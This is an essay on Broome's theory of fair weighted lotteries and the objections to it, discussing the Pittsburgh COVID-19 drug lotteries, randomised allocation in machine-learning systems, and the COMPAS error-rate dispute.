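Piller takes this possibility seriously, and first points out that some strengths are easy to compare. If two people have worked nine hours and one hour on a shared task, the timesheet gives the ratio of their claims. Broome would not recommend a lottery at 9 to 1, but six hours against five could be compared the same way, giving odds of about 55 to 45. Hours also form a ratio scale, since someone who has worked no hours has no claim of this kind. The two might still disagree about who had the harder part of the job, but that is an ordinary disagreement about the facts, and they could adjust the odds if they settled it.

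Piller describes two views of how much worse it is to lose an arm than a finger. On the first, expected utility theory and comparisons between people give a precise answer. On the second, losing an arm is much worse, and there is no further fact about how much. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood need a position in between, on which a precise answer exists but we can't find it. Piller sees no reason to prefer this to the other two. The position isn't odd in itself, since one person's pain may be worse than another's by a definite amount that no doctor can discover. But Piller is right that they need to argue for it.

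Even if there is no precise answer, there may be a range of acceptable ones. If pressed for figures, Piller would give the person about to lose an arm a chance of between about 75 and 98 per cent against the person about to lose a finger. A lottery needs specific odds, so he suggests picking a number at random from the range.

Choosing the percentage at random is not fully neutral, because the result depends on whether the hospital describes the range in percentages or ratios. If every percentage from 75 to 98 is equally likely, the two draws together give the person with the stronger claim an 86.5 per cent chance. The same range runs from a ratio of 3 to 1 up to 49 to 1. If the hospital instead picks the ratio at random, with every value equally likely, that person's chance rises to about 94.5 per cent and the other person's falls from 13.5 to about 5.5 per cent. Piller could say that both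 results lie within the range, so neither is unfair. But then the hospital could just as well choose 90 per cent and skip the first draw, which at most prevents somebody from choosing a number to suit a friend.

Both the range and the damage a mistake can do are so large because the claims are so unequal. Suppose the weaker claimant should have a chance of *q*, but the hospital mistakenly gives him *r*. Its lottery is off by the difference between *r* and *q*, while giving the good directly to the other person is off by *q*. The lottery is therefore closer to proportion than the direct award whenever *r* is above zero and below 2*q*.

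If *q* is 40 per cent, this allows any chance up to 80 per cent, and only a very careless hospital would exceed that. If *q* is a tenth of 1 per cent, as in Hooker's case, a hospital that gives the weaker claimant even a 1 per cent chance does worse than one that gives him none. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood are right that a lottery with the wrong odds is somewhat unfair. But Broome recommends a lottery when claims are roughly equal, and in those cases a lottery with the wrong odds is usually less unfair than no lottery. Their objection is strongest when claims are very unequal, and Broome does not recommend a lottery in those cases.

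### Experts who set the odds

Kirkpatrick and Eastwood also argue that Broome rejects the obvious ways to measure the strength of claims. A hospital could ask an authority to judge each claim, or it could follow a rule, such as a published table of points, but they think Broome argues against using either in these decisions. Since accurate odds seem to require one or the other, they conclude that "Broome undermines his own theory" (quoted by Piller).

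Broome's defenders disagree about this. Sharadin grants that neither method is acceptable on Broome's own terms. He replies only that every theory of fairness needs some account of strengths, so lacking one is not a fault particular to Broome's. Sharadin concedes a great deal here, because if Broome's reasons excluded every way of estimating strengths, his theory would be worse off than one that could use experts.

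Piller denies that Broome excludes experts. At the start of "Fairness", Broome compares lotteries with decisions by experts and mentions that experts may be biased. But his aim is to explain why a lottery could be better than the decision of a *good* expert, and he answers that an expert who understood fairness would hold a lottery herself. His objection is to an expert who weighs up all the reasons and chooses who gets the kidney. It does not apply to an expert who estimates the strengths of the claims and then leaves the choice to a lottery. Similarly, a hospital can use a rule, such as a table of points, to set the odds without using it to choose the winner.

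Piller's reading is better, though experts can still be biased when they only set the odds. In one of his examples, you would have to know your neighbour quite well to know how much she would enjoy a week alone in Sicily, and the people who know her well may also be fond of her. But a weighted lottery limits the effect of their fondness. Suppose two people have equal claims, and the expert overrates her friend's claim by half. The friend's chance rises from 50 to 60 per cent in a weighted lottery, but to 100 per cent if the expert gives the good to whoever she thinks has the stronger claim.

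### Whether other rules avoid the problem

Jain and colleagues reply to Kirkpatrick and Eastwood that the calculation objection applies to any way of allocating resources, including those based on utility or rights. Whoever allocates a kidney has to decide what matters and then predict it from incomplete information. Jain and colleagues regard this uncertainty as a further reason to use chance, because a hospital that allocates without chance commits itself fully to its mistakes.

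They are right that no rule removes the uncertainty, but different rules need different amounts of information. An equal lottery needs the least, because the hospital only has to know who has a claim. Giving the good to the person with the strongest claim requires a ranking, or at least knowing who comes first. Only a weighted lottery requires ratios between the strengths of the claims. We can rank Ann, Charles and Bryant without hesitation, so a doctor who follows the ranking can give Ann the dose without working out how many fingers an arm is worth.

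Utilitarians can't always avoid that question. If a surgeon can save either one person's arm or one finger for each of five others, she has to know whether losing an arm is more than five times as bad as losing a finger, though she doesn't need the exact ratio. A theory of rights may not need ratios, but someone still has to determine who has the right.

The equal lottery is simple because it ignores the strength of claims. If Ann and Bryant are both entered, Ann has an even chance of dying so that Bryant can have an even chance of keeping his finger. A sensible hospital would limit the lottery to patients whose lives were at risk, but it would then be sorting claims into strong and weak ones, and a patient just below the cutoff would get no chance.

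Choosing the strongest claim has a similar weakness when claims are close. Suppose two patients have claims of 51 and 49, and the hospital mistakenly estimates the first at 47. If it gives the kidney to whoever seems to have the stronger claim, the first patient loses a kidney she was certain to get. In a weighted lottery, the same mistake lowers her chance from 51 to about 49 per cent. A ranking requires less information than a weighted lottery, but a small error can reverse it when claims are nearly equal. Ranking is safest when claims are far apart, and in those cases Broome and his critics can agree to do without a lottery.

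### Amounts and strengths

Wintein and Heilmann distinguish the amount of a claim from its strength. The amount is how much of the good it would take to satisfy the claim in full. The strength is how much reason there is to satisfy it, compared with other people's claims. An allocator needs to know both, and can sometimes find the amounts in written records. Suppose Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40. He can look up both amounts, and if the claims are equally strong, he doesn't have to measure anything else.

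Now suppose that Abram needs his money more and this gives him a stronger claim. Romeo multiplies each debt by the strength of the creditor's claim and divides his 40 in proportion to the results. If Abram's claim is twice as strong, the weighted debts are 2 × 20 = 40 and 1 × 60 = 60, so Abram gets 16 and Benvolio gets 24. Abram has 80 per cent of what he is owed and Benvolio has 40 per cent, which is the correct ratio of 2 to 1. Different estimates of Abram's need would give different payments.

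| Strength of Abram's claim, compared with Benvolio's | Abram gets (owed 20) | Benvolio gets (owed 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 30 |
| 1.5 times | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| 2 times | 16 | 24 |
| 3 times | 20 | 20 |

Romeo can't look up which row is correct, so Sharadin is right that divisible goods raise the same problem as kidneys, but only when claims differ in strength. In many everyday divisions, such as repaying debts of the same kind, the claims differ only in amount.

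The strength of a claim is easily confused with its amount. The philosopher David Morrow described a case like Romeo's by saying that Benvolio's claim was three times as strong because the debt was three times as large. With 40 to share, this also gives payments of 10 and 30. But Wintein and Heilmann object that if each man has only a claim to some part of Romeo's money, nothing explains why Romeo has to pay out all 40 and not just 20. And if Romeo had 120, dividing it in the ratio of 1 to 3 would give Abram 30 and Benvolio 90, although Romeo owes them only 20 and 60.

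The amounts of claims can determine the odds of a lottery. Suppose Romeo's only possession is a jewel worth 20, which he can neither sell nor divide. If the two claims are equally strong, he could give Abram a one-quarter chance of the jewel and Benvolio three-quarters. On average, Abram would get 5 of the 20 he is owed and Benvolio 15 of his 60, a quarter in each case. But patients who need a kidney all need exactly one, so their claims have the same amount and the odds depend entirely on strength. In these cases, distinguishing amount from strength does not answer Kirkpatrick and Eastwood.

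### What the economics of bankruptcy adds

Economists have studied cases like Romeo's as bankruptcy problems. A bankruptcy problem consists of an estate, the claimants and the amount each one claims, but not the strength of their claims. Economists do not assume that the estate has to be divided in proportion. Wintein and Heilmann compare three of the many rules economists have studied. The proportional rule gives everyone the same percentage of their claim. Under constrained equal awards, everyone gets the same sum, except that nobody gets more than they claim. Under constrained equal losses, everyone gets the same sum less than they claim, except that nobody has to pay in. With 40 to divide, the rules give very different results.

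| Rule | Abram (owed 20) | Benvolio (owed 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10 | 30 |
| Constrained equal awards | 20 | 20 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0 | 40 |

One argument for the proportional rule is that creditors can't manipulate it by splitting or merging their claims. Suppose Benvolio transfers his claim to three friends in equal parts, so that Romeo now has four creditors, each owed 20. All three rules then give each creditor 10, so Benvolio's friends get 30 between them. With an undivided claim, Benvolio would have received the same 30 under the proportional rule, but 20 under equal awards and 40 under equal losses. Creditors can therefore gain by splitting a claim under equal awards and by merging claims under equal losses. Wintein and Heilmann accept that this resistance to manipulation may be useful, but they doubt that it has much to do with fairness.

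A few economists have added weights to bankruptcy problems. Wintein and Heilmann show that a weighted bankruptcy problem has the same mathematical form as a problem in which claims have both amounts and strengths. Their own rule for unequal claims, which pays debts in rounds, is the same as a weighted proportional rule that Casas-Méndez, Fragnelli and García-Jurado published in 2011. The economics therefore provides a well-understood way to turn weights into payments, but not a way to set the weights. The economist William Thomson says that a larger weight simply reflects a wish to treat a claimant more favourably.

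In one of Wintein and Heilmann's examples, the strengths of the claims are uncertain even though all the figures are known. Anton sells pizzas for 10 and Bernard sells ice creams for 6. They offer a joint ticket for one of each at 14, and Anton sells twice as many of these tickets as Bernard. They have to divide the 14. Perhaps each has a claim to the whole 14, and its strength depends on both the price of his product and his share of the sales. The strengths are then in the ratio of 10 × 2 to 6 × 1, so Anton gets about 10.77 and Bernard 3.23. But Anton would then earn more from a discounted pizza than from one at full price. Alternatively, perhaps their claims are to their usual prices of 10 and 6, and only the sales affect the strengths. Anton then gets 10, the most he can claim, and Bernard gets the other 4.

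Anton and Bernard have to decide what they have claims to, as a hospital has to decide whether patients have a claim to treatment or to a long life. Better data would not help Anton and Bernard decide, because they already know every price and every sale. Some of the difficulty that Kirkpatrick and Eastwood attribute to calculation comes from having to make this kind of decision.

### How far to bias the odds

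Even if we knew exactly how strong each claim was, we would still have to decide how much that strength should affect each person's chance of getting the good. Segal examines what different ways of combining people's expected benefits imply about this. Suppose a good would give one person a benefit of 30 and another a benefit of 15, and whoever goes without it gets a benefit of 0. Each row of the table shows the lottery that is best by a different standard.

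| What society maximises | Odds | Expected benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of expected benefits | 100:0 | 30 and 0 |
| The sum of their square roots | 67:33 | 20 and 5 |
| Their product | 50:50 | 15 and 7.5 |
| The smaller of the two | 33:67 | 10 and 10 |

Broome's formula corresponds to the square roots. Maximising the product always gives an equal lottery, whatever the benefits are. If *p* is the first person's chance, the product is *p*(1 − *p*) × 30 × 15, and changing the 30 or the 15 doesn't affect which *p* makes it largest. A society that maximised the product would therefore never need to compare people's benefits to set these odds. Anyone convinced by the calculation objection might see this as an advantage.

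Segal rejects the product because of what it implies about groups. Suppose a thousand people are stranded on one island and one person on each of a thousand others, and a boat with a thousand seats can visit only one island. Maximising the product would send the boat to the crowded island only half the time, and otherwise it would rescue just one person. With square roots, it would go to the crowded island with a probability of 1,000/1,001. This is clearly better, but it only weakly supports proportional odds between two individuals. Broome would send the boat to the thousand without a lottery, because he thinks the greater good overrides fairness.

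Segal argues more generally that a lottery should be able to reflect small differences. In a case of Frances Kamm's, a runaway trolley will kill one person if it goes left and a different person if it goes right. If it goes right, it will also destroy some flowers that many people enjoy. Kamm thinks the flowers are irrelevant. Segal agrees that they should not decide who lives, but he would let them change the odds very slightly. If losing the flowers would reduce the wellbeing of the survivor and each of ten other people by a thousandth, then under the square-root rule the trolley goes left with a probability of 50.4 per cent. He argues that if we allowed only equal lotteries and direct choices, then as the flowers became more valuable, one more flower would at some point settle which person dies.

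Broome would not tilt the odds, because the flowers are part of the general good and nobody owes their protection to either person. Segal can't make this distinction with his method, because it measures the strength of a claim by the benefit an allocation brings. He also sets aside the difficulty of comparing benefits between people, so he assumes we have the numbers that Kirkpatrick and Eastwood say we lack.

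But his argument about the extra flower does apply to Broome. Suppose the benefit of Ruth's malaria research gradually increases. On Broome's account, Tom keeps an even chance of the kidney until the benefit is just large enough to override fairness, and then he has no chance. This looks like the sudden drop that Broome finds implausible when one person is slightly less needy than another. Broome can reply that a tiny change in need should not suddenly make it *fair* to give someone no chance, whereas a coin toss remains the fair way to choose between Ruth and Tom however valuable her research becomes. The value of the research affects only whether the hospital ought to do the fair thing. To decide that, the hospital has to compare this value with the importance of fairness, which is at least as hard as comparing an arm with a finger.

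## Weighted lotteries in hospitals and in machine-learning systems

In the spring of 2020, hospitals in western Pennsylvania did not have enough of the antiviral drug remdesivir for all their patients with COVID-19. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) held a weighted lottery across 21 hospitals, so its staff had to choose actual odds. White, McCreary and colleagues write in *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics* (2022) that they believe this was the first weighted lottery for a scarce treatment in clinical medicine.

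### The remdesivir lottery

The lottery's goals came from the Pennsylvania Department of Health's *Ethical Allocation Framework for Emerging Treatments of COVID-19*, under which hospitals should maximise the benefit to the community, give every eligible patient a chance, and reduce disparities in how the disease affects different groups. The department advised against both an equal lottery and first-come, first-served allocation, because neither would reduce disparities or maximise the benefit to the community.

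Staff calculated a baseline chance by dividing the number of courses of the drug by the number of patients they expected before the next delivery. They then raised or lowered that chance for four groups.

| Group | Change to the baseline chance | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of disadvantaged neighbourhoods | +25% | Reducing disparities |
| Front-line essential workers | +25% | Reducing disparities |
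| Patients likely to die within a year from another condition | −50% | Better outcomes across the population |
| Patients on a ventilator or an artificial lung | −50% | The drug was less likely to help them |

The percentages are shares of the baseline. In the hospitals' example, the baseline is 50 per cent and the patient is a nurse's aide from a very disadvantaged neighbourhood. His chance is 0.5 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 75 per cent. A computer picks a number from 1 to 100, and he gets the drug if the number is 75 or lower.

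Each patient has a separate draw, so the chances can be proportional to the weights without anyone adding up the strengths of all the claims. But they can't always stay proportional when the drug is fairly plentiful. If the baseline is 70 per cent, the nurse's aide should have a chance of 105 per cent. This problem was real. Patients on ventilators would have had an average chance of 70 per cent in an unweighted lottery, so the supply must sometimes have covered at least that share of patients.

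The shortage lasted 24 days, during which 93 patients were eligible for 55 courses. Essential workers had an average chance of 60 per cent, compared with 47 per cent in an unweighted lottery. For people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods the figures were 57 and 48 per cent, and for patients close to death they were 26 and 42 per cent. Staff therefore did apply the weights, but there is much less evidence that the weights changed who got the drug. Healio's *Weighted ‘lottery’ increased access to remdesivir early in COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) reported that 61 per cent of the courses went to essential workers and people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, who made up 56 per cent of the patients. The difference is about three courses, which could easily be luck.

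A patient who lost was not entered again the next day. *Design and Implementation of a Weighted Lottery* (McCreary 2024), a set of slides about the project, gives the extremely limited supply as the reason. A better argument for the rule is that the baseline already allowed for everyone expected before the next delivery, so a single draw gave people the same chance whenever they arrived. Daily draws would have favoured patients who stayed in hospital longer. The rule seems to imply that losing a draw uses up a person's claim, which is hard to defend, but this argument does not depend on that view. In effect, the hospitals dealt in advance with the problem of the sailors who fall overboard after the first draw. But this works only if the forecast is right, and the drug ran out for the last three days of the shortage.

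### Which weights reflect claims?

Since Broome would not let the general good tilt the odds, each of these weights would have to reflect the strength of a claim.

The lower chance for patients likely to die within a year seems to be justified by the general good. Its purpose was to improve outcomes across the population, and someone with terminal cancer needs to survive COVID-19 as much as anyone else. He would have a weaker claim if claims were to extra years of life. But then an 85-year-old would also have a weaker claim than a 30-year-old, and the hospitals did not lower anyone's chances because of age.

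The weight for patients on ventilators is less clear. The hospitals added it when evidence emerged that remdesivir helped these patients less. A large enough drop in effectiveness probably weakens a patient's claim, as with a transplant that is unlikely to succeed. But the claim might weaken much more slowly than the expected benefit, and nothing suggests that it falls by exactly half.

Essential workers could have a higher chance for at least three reasons. One is the general good, if the aim is to get nurses and bus drivers back to work. Another is gratitude, which is on Broome's list of grounds, if other people owe them something for the risks they took. The third is that favouring them reduces disparities between racial groups, because front-line workers are disproportionately people of colour, as White mentions in *Mitigating Inequities with a Weighted Lottery to Allocate Scarce COVID-19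 Medications*. The state did not allow hospitals to consider race directly. These reasons cover different people. A white bus driver from a comfortable suburb may be owed gratitude, but giving him the drug would not reduce racial disparities.

The weight for disadvantaged neighbourhoods is the one that most plausibly reflects a claim. White argues that we show equal respect for everyone by mitigating the conditions that make disadvantaged people bear the greatest burden of the pandemic. If a public body owes this to the people who live in those conditions, their disadvantage can strengthen their claims. But nobody owes a particular patient a smaller gap between two groups' death rates. The hospitals also measured disadvantage by address, using an index of poverty, education, employment and housing, so a rich person in a poor area got the higher chance while a poor person in a rich area did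 not. Sharadin would say that a rough estimate is acceptable if nothing better is available, and probably nothing better was available during the pandemic.

In June 2020 the hospitals also raised the odds for pregnant patients. If they did so because the woman herself was in greater danger, their reason concerned her need, but if they did so to benefit her baby, it raises the same difficulty as the interests of Tom's children.

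How we classify the weights makes a large difference to some patients. Suppose an essential worker has terminal cancer and the baseline chance is 50 per cent. With both weights applied, his chance is 37.5 per cent. It should be 62.5 per cent if only his work grounds a claim, and 50 per cent if neither fact does.

Adding the weights together can also leave an eligible patient with no chance at all, although the state wanted every eligible patient to have one. A patient who was on a ventilator and likely to die within a year would lose 50 per cent of the baseline chance twice. Multiplying the weights would leave him with a quarter of the baseline.

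The hospitals' lottery was a compromise between several aims, only some of which concern what people are owed. Influential recommendations published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* early in the pandemic were closer to Broome's theory. According to *Lottery or Triage?*, a study of public preferences, they included maximising benefits and using random allocation, such as a lottery, among patients with similar prognoses. The general good then helps determine whether there is a lottery, but it does not affect the odds.

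### The antibody lottery

UPMC held another weighted lottery in the winter of 2021–22, for tixagevimab and cilgavimab, a combination of two antibodies that helped protect people with weak immune systems from catching COVID-19. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first delivery contained 450 doses for more than 200,000 potentially eligible people. A committee divided these people into three groups by how badly their immune systems were impaired, and entered only the 10,834 people in the worst-affected group in the lottery.

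At least nine-tenths of the people who might have benefited therefore had no chance of a dose from the first delivery. Excluding them does not fit Broome's statement that weaker claims require some satisfaction, but it does fit his condition that a lottery is for roughly equal claims. The committee decided who entered the draw according to need, then ignored differences in need among the entrants.

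The 1,800 people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods had two entries each and the other 9,034 people had one, making 12,634 entries for 450 doses. McCreary notes that other weights were not practical. People with two entries had about a 7.1 per cent chance of winning a dose and people with one had about a 3.6 per cent chance. In an equal lottery, everyone would have had about a 4.2 per cent chance. People from disadvantaged neighbourhoods won 131 of the doses, compared with about 75 in simulations of an equal lottery.

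McCreary and colleagues give two reasons for the extra entry. People in these neighbourhoods were more likely to catch the virus, for example because of crowded housing, so protecting them would benefit the community. They were also more likely to belong to groups with high death rates. The risk of infection counts in both of the ways that Piller describes, and an extra entry can't separate them. A person's own danger increases her need for the drug and so strengthens her claim, while the danger that she will infect her neighbours concerns the general good.

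It is also unclear why the extra entry should double a person's chance, when living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood raised it by only a quarter in the remdesivir lottery. The risk of catching COVID-19 may justify part of the difference, since it matters for a preventive drug but not for patients who already have the disease. But a second entry was also easy to arrange, and the published reasons do not show that anyone's claim was twice as strong as anyone else's.

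Only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Another 181 declined it, staff could not reach 86 by telephone, and 46 turned out to be ineligible, for example because they were in hospital. The remaining 12 accepted but did not go through with the injection. There were 41 Black winners, about nine more than in the simulated equal lottery, but only three of them received the drug, compared with 118 of the 402 white winners. Although the lottery had slightly favoured Black patients, about 0.4 per cent of eligible Black patients received a dose from this round, compared with 1.2 per cent of eligible white patients.

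Staff failed to reach about 24 per cent of the Black winners and 19 per cent of the white winners. In Broome's theory, the importance of this depends on what people had a claim to. If they had a claim to an offer, the hospitals satisfied it whenever they reached the winner. If they had a claim to treatment, a person's chance depended on the telephone call as well as the draw. A winner who understood the offer and declined it gave up her claim, but one whom staff couldn't reach did not. The stakes were lower than with a kidney, because everyone in the worst-affected group had an offer by late February 2022. The lottery determined who had to wait, though waiting without protection during a pandemic could still be dangerous.

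### Lotteries based on predictions

The Pittsburgh hospitals could look up a patient's address and ask about her job. Many institutions instead use machine learning, in which a computer program finds patterns in past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones. An employer, for example, may use a program to score applicants and then interview those with the highest scores. Jain and colleagues want to add chance to allocations like these.

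They take two conditions from Broome's theory. People with stronger claims should have a better chance, and everyone with a claim should have some chance. Like Broome's loose reading of "proportion", these conditions require only a ranking of claims, so they allow very different odds. If three people have claims of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a single good, chances of 35, 33 and 32 per cent meet both conditions, and so do chances of 98, 1.5 and 0.5 per cent.

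Jain and colleagues' formal conditions also omit something that Broome considers essential. They specify what must happen when one claim is stronger than another, but not when two claims are equal, as Ruth's and Tom's are. An allocator could give two patients with equal claims chances of 90 and 10 per cent without breaking either condition.

Jain and colleagues' proposed lottery does better than this because it gives equal claims equal chances. When there are several units of a good, the allocator draws one winner at a time, applying Broome's formula in each round to the claims still in the draw.

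Suppose two units are available for people with claims of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first person has a 0.6 chance of winning the first round. She can also win the second round after either of the others has won the first, so her overall chance is

0.6 + 0.3 × (0.6/0.7) + 0.1 × (0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.92.

The same calculation gives the others about 0.78 and 0.29. The chances add up to 2, as they must when there are two units.

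| Method | Claim of 0.6 | Claim of 0.3 | Claim of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact proportion | 1.2 (impossible) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Drawing one winner at a time | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| One unit to the strongest claim, then a weighted draw | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The chances cannot be exactly proportional to the claims here, as they could not with two kidneys for three patients, and the last row uses the method of drawing one winner per round. This method makes the chances more equal than the claims. The first person's claim is twice as strong as the second's, but her chance is only about 1.2 times as high.

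This happens even when exact proportionality is possible. With two units and claims of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, proportional chances would be 1, 0.6 and 0.4. Drawing one winner at a time gives about 0.84, 0.68 and 0.49. Curtis's method of choosing between pairs would give the proportional chances exactly, by assigning the units to the first and second person with probability 0.6 and to the first and third with probability 0.4. So the proposed lottery meets its designers' two conditions but does not always give what Broome describes as the ideal.

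### Randomising near the cut-off

Hooker's case of the life and the finger led Jain and colleagues to also propose a partial lottery. The allocator gives some places to the people with the strongest claims, then holds a weighted lottery for the remaining places among the people whose claims are closest to the cut-off. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants for 250 places and the allocator randomises half the places. The top 125 applicants are guaranteed a place, the next 250 enter the lottery for the other 125 places, and the bottom 625 get nothing.

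They tested this on Swiss records from 2003 of 78,294 unemployed people who had received no help, such as job-search assistance or training. Three types of model predicted who would stay out of work for at least a year, as 44 per cent of these people did. The researchers imagined a programme with places for a quarter of them and measured its utility as the share of places that went to people who stayed unemployed that long. Giving the places to those with the highest predictions produced an average utility of 63.3 per cent. Randomising half of the places near the cut-off lowered this by about 0.8 percentage points.

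Choosing people entirely at random would achieve about 44 per cent, so the partial lottery keeps almost all the benefit of prediction. Little is lost because the models can barely distinguish between people near the cut-off. Someone just above the line is only slightly more likely to stay unemployed than someone just below it, so these are the nearly equal claims for which Broome recommends a lottery.

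But the partial lottery moves the sudden drop in people's chances without removing it. The applicant ranked 375th has a somewhat less than even chance, and the applicant ranked 376th has none, though their predictions may be almost identical. The allocator could avoid this by gradually reducing the chances to zero at the lower edge of the lottery. Broome would still object that people with weaker claims get no chance, unless he thinks their claims are too unequal for a lottery.

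Jain and colleagues also tried basing the odds on how uncertain each prediction was. They trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all 11 placed in the top quarter got a place, and everyone else's odds depended on how many versions had placed them there. With one type of model, this randomised about a third of the places with a loss of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for randomising the same number near the cut-off.

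This method takes fewer resources, but it has a different justification. Its odds depend on how confident we are that someone has one of the strongest claims, not on how strong her claim is. If the models became perfect, all the versions would agree and there would be no lottery, even between claims of 51 and 49. Broome wants a lottery between such claims even when we know their strengths exactly.

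Another of their methods is harder to defend on any theory of claims. It identifies people who are unlike most others in the data and raffles any places they would have won among all such people, with equal chances. The Swiss test raffled about 2 per cent of the places among 20 per cent of the people, so each had roughly one chance in forty. Someone with a very high prediction could lose an almost certain place because few people resembled her. If her prediction is unreliable, her case deserves a closer look, but that is a poor reason to treat her claim as no stronger than anyone else's in the raffle.

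All these tests depend on knowing what the claims are. In the Swiss example, Jain and colleagues suppose that the longer someone would stay unemployed without help, the stronger her claim to it. That is a reasonable measure of need, but the people who would be out of work longest may not be those whom training would help most. Someone who had paid into the system for thirty years might also think her contributions strengthened her claim. Basing claims on benefit or contributions instead would change both the odds and the measured loss from using a lottery.

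### People whom everyone rejects

When many employers use the same model, they may all reject the same applicant. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60 per cent of the hundred largest American companies use the same vendor's hiring tools. They measure the problem with the systemic exclusion rate, the proportion of people who get nothing from any decision-maker.

Suppose three employers each interview 250 of the same 1,000 applicants. If all three use the same ranking, they interview the same 250 people and the other 750 get no interview. If each holds a separate lottery with equal chances, an applicant has a 0.75³ chance of missing all three, so about 422 people get no interview. Weighted lotteries would leave out somewhat more people, because those with weak claims would lose more often.

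Jain and colleagues simulated this with several patterns of claims, including mostly weak, mostly strong and mostly average ones. They added small random errors to each decision-maker's estimates. Weighted lotteries substantially reduced the exclusion rate in every pattern. With mostly average claims and more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that gave up 2 per cent of expected utility reduced exclusion by more than 20 per cent.

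Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that this kind of benefit disappears when people want a job. Each person takes only one job, so once an employer hires the top candidate, the next employer hires someone else. If there are 750 jobs for 1,000 people, 250 go without whether the employers use one ranking, many rankings or a lottery. Interviews are different because one applicant can have several, but Hedden and Raghavan reply that an interview is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. They are right about the number of people left without work, but this does not settle whether those people should have had a chance. Broome's argument for lotteries does not depend on reducing the number of losers, since a coin toss between two patients for one kidney always leaves one without it.

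They also object that Broome gives no argument for unequal chances and merely finds them plausible, and that fairness may require giving goods to the people with the strongest claims. The first objection understates his case, since they quote his argument about nearly equal claims. But if merit grounds claims at all, that argument applies only to a limited extent in hiring, because applicants often differ a great deal in merit.

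Their best point is that giving everyone some chance is not always closer to the ideal than giving some people none. If two people should have chances of 90 and 10 per cent, giving the good to the first outright misses those chances by 10 percentage points, while tossing a coin misses them by 40. Using several models may give everyone a chance, but those chances need not be proportional to people's claims. The objection does not apply to a lottery whose odds the employer has deliberately matched to the claims.

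### Putting benefit first

Some recent work on scarce goods combines chance with the general good in ways that Broome does not. *Improving on a Lottery* (2025) starts from an existing lottery, which may already be weighted for administrative priorities, and looks for a rule that produces more benefit without moving too far from that lottery. Maximising benefit alone would often remove chance, because everyone with a high enough predicted gain would get the treatment. Staying close to the lottery preserves its legitimacy and lets the institution keep learning which treatments work. White saw a similar advantage in the hospital lotteries, since comparing winners with losers is a natural experiment. Legitimacy and learning are good reasons for randomness, but neither is a duty owed to the people in the draw.

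*Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) includes an algorithm that explicitly puts the number of transplants ahead of fairness. In a kidney exchange, a patient whose willing donor is incompatible with her can swap donors with another patient in the same position. The algorithm considers only the sets of swaps that produce the most transplants. It then chooses among them by a lottery that makes the lowest chance of a transplant as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

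Suppose Jonas could swap with either Iris or Kemal, but Iris and Kemal can't swap with each other. Only one swap can go ahead, and it will include Jonas. The algorithm gives Iris and Kemal an even chance each and Jonas a certainty, although all three may have equal claims. Jonas's chance is always the sum of the other two, so a lottery could make all three equal only by giving everyone no chance of a kidney. Broome would call that outcome perfectly fair, but it is easier to think that Jonas's good luck gives the others no complaint against the hospital, since reducing his chance would only reduce theirs.

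Some fair rules sacrifice more benefit than others. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) compares several definitions of fairness with choosing the people who bring the most utility, and shows that the loss of utility can be unlimited. A version of "proportional fairness" limits the loss. But that term comes from resource allocation theory, where it concerns people's utilities, not the strength of their claims, so the result does not show that Broome's lotteries sacrifice little benefit.

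### Error rates as chances

Broome's theory also figures in a dispute about whether predictions are fair to different racial groups. American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will commit further crimes. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. The program's developer replied that among defendants with the same prediction, similar proportions of each group reoffended.

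A program usually can't be fair in both senses. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of the people who will reoffend and 20 per cent of those who won't, in two groups of 100. If 50 people in the first group will reoffend, it flags 40 of them and 10 others, so 80 per cent of its flags are right. If only 20 people in the second group will reoffend, it flags 16 of them and 16 others, so only 50 per cent of its flags are right. The error rates are the same in both groups, but a flagged person in the first group is more likely to reoffend than a flagged person in the second.

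Holm (2023), in *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that both standards apply Broome's principle and differ only in what grounds a claim. On one view, everyone who will not in fact reoffend has an equal claim to release, and so should have an equal chance of it whatever their race. On the other, people with the same prediction have equal claims. Holm thinks claims depend on facts about people rather than predictions about them, which favours equal error rates. This makes good sense of the dispute, since someone who will not reoffend does not seem to lose her claim to release because a program has misjudged her. But the argument works only if equal error rates give people equal chances.

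Castro and Loi argue in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that equal error rates across groups do not guarantee individuals equal chances, because the chances of people within a group may differ. Suppose there are 100 people who will not reoffend in each of four groups, and a program wrongly flags 30 Black women, 10 Black men, 10 white women and 30 white men. The error rate is 20 per cent for women, for men, for Black people and for white people, but it is 30 per cent for Black women and 10 per cent for Black men.

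Dividing people into smaller groups doesn't solve the problem, because most such programs are deterministic. Once a defendant's details are entered, the result is settled, so her chance of a wrong flag is 0 or 1 even if the rate for her group is 20 per cent. The 20 per cent is an epistemic probability for someone who knows only her group, as one half was under the pancreas rule.

Castro adds that we can't learn how to treat claims of different strengths by comparing error rates. Suppose a court offers vouchers for therapy, and people who would otherwise commit more crimes need it more. Equal error rates are a way of treating similar claims alike, so the court can't use them to work out how much better the neediest people's chances should be.

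Criminal justice may also be the wrong place to apply Broome's theory. Jain and colleagues exclude it from their argument for lotteries because a defendant's claim to a correct verdict does not compete with anyone else's. Acquitting one innocent person does not prevent a court from acquitting another. This seems right, and it means that equal error rates can't be all that defendants are owed. A court could equalise them by wrongly detaining more people in the group that had been better off. In Broome's terms, that would improve comparative fairness while leaving more claims unsatisfied.

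### Counterfactual chances

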